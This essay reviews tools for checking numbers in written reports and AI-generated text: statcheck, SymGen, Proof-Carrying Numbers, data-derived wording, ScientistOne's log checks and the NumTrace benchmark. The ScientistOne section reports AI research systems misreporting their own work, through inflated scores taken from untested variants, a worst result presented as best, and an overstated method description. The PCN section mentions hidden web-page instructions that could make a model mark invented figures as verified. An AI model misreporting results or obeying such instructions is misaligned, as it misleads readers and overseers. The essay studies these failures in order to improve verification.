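Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues applied statcheck to 258,105 results in 16,695 articles for *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (2015). About half of the articles (49.6%) contained at least one inconsistent p-value. In 12.9% of the articles, an inconsistency moved a result across the 0.05 threshold. Such errors affected 1.56% of the results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. The imbalance could come from authors rounding p-values down or checking welcome results less carefully, or from journals preferring to publish them.

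Statcheck cannot identify which number is wrong. If an author types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for a test statistic, the program will report a mismatch even though the p-value is right.

The accuracy of statcheck is disputed. In a validation sample of 49 articles, it read 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand, and most of those it missed were in tables or had an extra figure in the middle. A 2017 postscript to Schmidt's *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) used newer validation data to estimate that 29 of the 48 results statcheck flagged were really inconsistent, and that it missed about 27 other inconsistent results. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) advises against using it at all, partly because it handles one-tailed tests and corrected p-values badly.

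Even an imperfect check may improve what authors submit. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* covers more than 7,000 articles and finds that inconsistencies fell faster in two journals that adopted statcheck than in two similar journals that did not. The study was not randomized, so other changes in editorial policy may have contributed.

Of the five faults, statcheck catches some false numbers, and it catches an unsupported verdict only when the recalculated p-value falls on the other side of 0.05 from the reported one. It would not flag "t(28) = 1.10, p = .28, so the treatment has no effect", because the numbers agree with each other. Murphy and colleagues estimate that most psychology articles that discuss a non-significant finding make this mistake of treating it as evidence of no effect.

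### References in place of numbers

Language models can write the kind of document that Sweave produces. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method in which a model receives a table of data and writes field names where the numbers should go. A separate program fills in the values. In a report on a basketball match, the model might write a reference to the visiting team's points, which the program replaces with the score. Readers can point at a number to see which field it came from.

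In summaries of 20 basketball games, GPT-3.5 referred to the right data field 99.8% of the time and GPT-4 99.5% of the time. Searching the data for a matching number after the text was written found the right field less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several places. For example, a player may have six rebounds and six assists.

On 32 questions about company finances, the share of acceptable answers from GPT-3.5, the weaker model, fell from 94% to 66% when it had to write references. The share from GPT-4 fell much less.

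Sixty people then checked game summaries, some of which contained a wrong number. With the references visible, they took 20% less time and felt 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors. The references helped readers locate each number in the data but did not make them check it more carefully.

SymGen prevents misquoted numbers wherever the model uses a reference, because the program copies the values. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a reference can still be wrong. For example, the model could insert both teams' scores correctly into a sentence that names the wrong winner.

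### Proof-Carrying Numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank paper, proposes a stricter rule for displaying numbers. A language model may retrieve the correct figure from a database and still print a different one beside a genuine citation. Under PCN, the program that displays the answer marks a number as verified only after checking it against the database record.

The procedure has four steps:

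1. A retrieval program fetches records from a trusted source. Each record, which Solatorio calls a claim, has an identifier, a value and a unit, and specifies what the value measures, for which country or other entity, and when.
2. The model writes its answer and encloses each number in a tag with the identifier of a record. The number and its tag form a claim-bound token.
3. The display program looks up the record and compares the two values under a matching policy.
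4. It shows the number with a verification mark, with a warning or with no mark.

Suppose a model writes, "Unemployment fell sharply to 4.2%." It tags 4.2 with the identifier of a record that gives the national unemployment rate in October as 4.1837%. Whether the number passes depends on the policy. Let $v$ be the number in the text and $v^*$ the value in the record. An exact policy requires $v=v^*$. A rounding policy requires the two to be equal after rounding to a chosen number of decimal places. A tolerance policy requires

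$$|v-v^*|\le\max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|)$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ is a margin in proportion to the value, and the text must also include a qualifier such as "about". With $\delta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.01$, the allowed error here is 0.1. The policies give these results:

| Policy | Text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | "4.2%" | Warning |
| Rounded to one decimal place | "4.2%" | Verified |
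| Within 0.1, with a qualifier | "about 4.2%" | Verified |
| Within 0.1, with a qualifier | "4.2%" | Warning |
| Rounded to a whole number | "4.4%" | Verified |

A fourth kind of policy accepts different ways of writing the same quantity, such as "1.3 million" for 1,300,000.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the rounding rule. It rounds both values before comparing them, so under whole-number rounding any figure from about 3.5 to 4.5 would pass for 4.1837. The paper's introduction gives a growth rate of 6%, when the official figure is 5.7%, as an example of the errors that PCN should prevent, but a later example verifies 6 against 5.7 because the policy there allows rounding to whole numbers. Readers who see a verification mark therefore need to know which policy produced it. Solatorio suggests that data providers could publish suitable policies with their data, such as exact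 matching for drug doses and one decimal place for economic growth.

### Why the display program does the checking

In PCN, the language model can propose a record for each number, but a separate program looks up the record and assigns the mark. If the model assigned the marks itself, it could put a tick beside an invented figure, and a malicious instruction hidden in a web page could cause it to do so. Solatorio proves that no text the model writes can change the program's decision. The proof doesn't cover how the page looks, so the designers still have to make sure that a tick typed by the model doesn't resemble a real one.

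A number without a mark may be correct, but it is unchecked because the model gave no record for it. Solatorio calls such numbers bare, and calls a number flagged if the model gave a record but the comparison failed. Most chatbots display every figure the same way, which encourages readers to trust them all equally. PCN instead treats a number as unverified until it passes the comparison.

Solatorio proves several other properties, including that every verified number matches some record and that a stricter policy never verifies a number that a looser one would reject. The proofs are short because these properties follow almost directly from how the program works. The paper has little evidence on how well the method works in practice. If a model tags only a third of its numbers, the other two thirds will be unmarked even if they are all correct. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which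 models tagged numbers reasonably often but gives no rates.

SymGen's guarantee is at least as strong as PCN's for a number that has a reference, because the model cannot misquote it. PCN gives the model more freedom in how to write the number. It also explicitly warns when a number does not match, which matters if a model does not follow its instructions.

Solatorio also suggests that data providers could sign their records cryptographically. Like the cryptographic proofs of explanations for loan applicants, a signature would show that nobody had altered the record, but the figure in it could still be wrong.

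### "Fell" and "sharply"

In the sentence about unemployment, PCN can check only "4.2%". To check "fell", the display program would also need September's rate and a rule for comparing the two. If September's rate was 4.0%, unemployment rose, but the program would still put a verification mark beside "4.2%". Solatorio leaves to future work numbers calculated from several records, such as differences and ratios.

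If September's rate was 4.3%, "fell" is true but "sharply" is doubtful, and there is no record to check "sharply" against. This is a tone shift, and the mark beside the number may even make "sharply" more convincing. Solatorio warns that users may take a mark as a guarantee of the whole answer.

The model can also attach a real number to the wrong thing. Suppose it tags 4.2 with the record for a neighbouring country, where unemployment was 4.2%. The display program finds the record and the values match, so the number passes even under the exact policy. A reader could notice the mistake by opening the record's details, but the program does not compare those details with the sentence.

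In Solatorio's demonstration, a model answered a question about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 by writing that growth "is projected to be" 5.69%. The retrieved record gave 5.69201612823412, so the display program, which was using the exact policy, showed a warning about the harmless rounding. Nothing in the record describes the figure as a projection, but the program had no way to check that wording.

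### Words calculated from data

Readers can check a comparative word if it, like the numbers, is calculated from the data. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Bond, Piscitelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that replaces phrases in a finished article with code in Fluid, a programming language that records which data each output depends on. In one sentence, a neural network's training time is "growing from 67 seconds to 106 seconds". A short function compares the two times and prints "growing", "shrinking" or "unchanging". Readers can point at the word to highlight the two times it was calculated from.

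A similar function could print "fell" or "rose" in the sentence about unemployment. Fixed rules determine these words, as they do the stock phrases of the Automatic Statistician. But a language model has to work out which rule and which data an existing phrase needs. The author then approves or rejects the code. If the author's claim is false, the code may print a different word, and the author can accept the correction.

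GPT-4o wrote code that produced the right phrase 74.9% of the time when the prompt included the phrase and 57.1% of the time when it did not. It succeeded in 97% of cases that involved finding a largest or smallest value, 20% of those that involved a difference, and none that involved a ranking.

When the model has access to the phrase, the tool requests new code until the output matches. The code can therefore be wrong and still print the right words. Bond and colleagues looked for such cases by changing the data and rerunning the code, and found at least one error of this kind in 121 of 300 test runs. In one, the code looked up the time for a network called LSTM2, although the sentence was about LSTM. The author would probably not have noticed, because the original output looked right. Bond and colleagues used these tests only to evaluate the tool and have not yet built them into it.

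The tool leaves some words as ordinary text. In the article Bond and colleagues use as their main example, one network gives "significantly better" accuracy than another. The code calculates "better" but not "significantly", so if new data reduced the difference to almost nothing, the document would still print "significantly better". Bond and colleagues expect adverbs such as "sharply" to be difficult because their meaning is subjective and depends on context.

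An organization could remove some of that subjectivity by defining its terms. For example, a statistics office might reserve "sharply" for monthly changes of at least half a percentage point. A program could then print the word only when the data met that rule. People could still argue about the threshold, but authors could no longer disagree about whether to call a fall of 0.1 points sharp.

### Research papers linked to logs

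Google's ScientistOne, an AI system that carries out research and writes papers about it, applies similar checks to a whole article (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, *ScientistOne*, 2026). As it writes, the system tags each sentence that contains a number with a pointer to a line in its experiment log. A verifier then extracts both numbers and accepts the pair if they differ by no more than 5%.

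In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) passed. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms. The verifier treated "80GB", the memory of a computer chip, as an experimental result, and read a mathematical subscript as −1. Meng and colleagues found two to four real mismatches and conclude that the true match rate is about 99%. But they report inspecting only the failures, so the 627 passes may include numbers that happened to be close to a value on the wrong log line.

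A 5% tolerance is also wide for research of this kind, where methods often differ by less. Suppose a new method scores 80 and an existing one scores 82. A paper could report 83 for the new method, reversing their ranking, and both numbers would pass.

A score copied accurately from a log can still be wrong for the paper if the log describes a different experiment, so Meng and colleagues also reran the programs that accompanied the papers and compared their scores with the published ones. All 12 of ScientistOne's papers on tasks with reproducible scores passed. An earlier system, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, passed in only 5 of 12. In four of its seven failures, the writing model had taken a score from another stage of the research. One paper reported 25.39, but the program submitted with it scored 22.79. The higher score came from a variant of the program that the system had tested but not submitted.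 Because that score appeared in the system's files, a check that only looked for it there would have found nothing wrong.

In a paper on a task where the goal was to minimize a cost, another system, DeepScientist, wrote that higher was better. It reported a cost of 1,035.1 accurately but presented it as the best result when it was the worst.

ScientistOne tries to catch such conclusions by having a second language model check for exaggeration and contradictions before the final draft. This is less reliable than comparing numbers. Some of ScientistOne's papers still used phrases such as "near-optimal", which the verifier did not fully catch because they contain no number to compare. One paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, although the program was a fixed routing procedure that used no language model.

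### Right number, wrong account

Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, measured how often language models attach true numbers to the wrong thing. They asked 540 questions about documents that American companies and investors had filed with the financial regulator, the SEC. For example, when asked how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in a filing, but it is the holding of a single firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

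NumTrace records where each number in a report came from and how the model calculated it, then gives three verdicts. The value verdict covers whether the digits and arithmetic match the source. The binding verdict covers whether the number refers to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope stated in the report. The support verdict covers whether the cited document is authoritative and supports both the value and the binding. The 256 shares pass on value but fail on binding and support.

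Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. Let $V_i$ be 1 if claim $i$ passes on value and 0 if it fails, and let $B_i$ be the same for binding. Over $N$ claims, the error rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\,(1-B_i)$$

A claim adds to the sum only if its value is right and its binding is wrong. The three models gave these results:

| Model | Value passes | Binding passes | Support passes | Right number, wrong account |
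|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% |

These errors made up between 67.5% and 81.8% of each model's failing claims, so a check that only looked for each number in its source would have missed most of the failures. Some of the errors were large. For example, Claude read a column in dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as $0.54 million. The claim still passed the check on value because that check ignores scale.

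The questions about groups of investors were the hardest. About 91% of the claims passed the value check, but only 41.9% to 48.5% passed the binding check, depending on the model. In half of the errors, the model gave one firm's holding as the group's total. The benchmark has only nine usable groups, so these rates are uncertain. The models also used a limited search tool, which found all the necessary passages for only 57% of questions in a separate test. With better search, they might have made fewer of these mistakes.

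The definition is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, which produces a wrong answer rather than a mislabelled number. Without the claims that failed only because their calculated result was wrong, the share of failing claims that fit the definition drops to between 54% and 72%.

Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of mistake in their own scoring program, which raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 claims. Judging by this review, about 20% of the program's failing verdicts on binding were wrong, as were about 5% of its passing ones. The program also could not score 36.8% of Claude's claims, compared with 4.3% of GPT-6 Astra's.

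NumTrace checks only part of a phrase such as "fell by 3 million". Its value check requires the direction to match the figures the model used, but not the correct answer. Of 350 claims about a change that passed the value check, 20 had the wrong direction. All 20 failed the binding check for other reasons, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a claim with the wrong direction could pass both checks.

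A bank could not run NumTrace as it stands on a new analyst's report, because the binding verdict relies on answers that Zhu and colleagues worked out beforehand with 216 rules for reading the filings. They suggest a future system could determine the right binding from the filing rules and the machine-readable labels that companies attach to their accounts. PCN would need something similar, since it would verify the number 256 if the model tagged that number with the record for the single firm.

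Ordinary prose may have no records to tag. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes a method for such sources, which removes sentences from a document until it has a small passage from which the same model still gives the same answer. Asking a model to name its source is much less reliable. The passages that GPT-4o named reproduced its answer 74% of the time, and those that Gemini 2 Flash named did so 53% of the time. The method finds where an answer came from, even if the answer is wrong. For the Take-Two question, it might return the row with 256 shares, which would at least let a reader see that the row belongs to one firm.

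### Omissions and causes

None of these programs would flag the added claim if the sentence about unemployment continued, "thanks to the government's new training scheme". The number would keep its mark, even though the database has no record of why the rate changed. A display program could highlight words such as "because" and "thanks to" as unchecked, much as PCN leaves some numbers unmarked, but it would also highlight many harmless sentences.

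Selection is easier to detect in principle, because the software has a record of which data the model received. Suppose the retrieval program returned the national rate, which fell to 4.2%, and the rate for people under 25, which rose to 11%. If the answer mentions only the first, the display program could list the second as retrieved but unused. Solatorio does not propose this check, but PCN already keeps the records and tags it would need.

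Such a list would still include only records the model had retrieved. In PCN the model selects which records to retrieve, so it could retrieve only the national rate, and the list of unused records would be empty. Retrieving a fixed set of records for each kind of question would prevent that. For a whole research project, the list could become very long. Peng would like readers to see analyses that researchers ran but left out, but warns that a complete record of every step would overwhelm readers.
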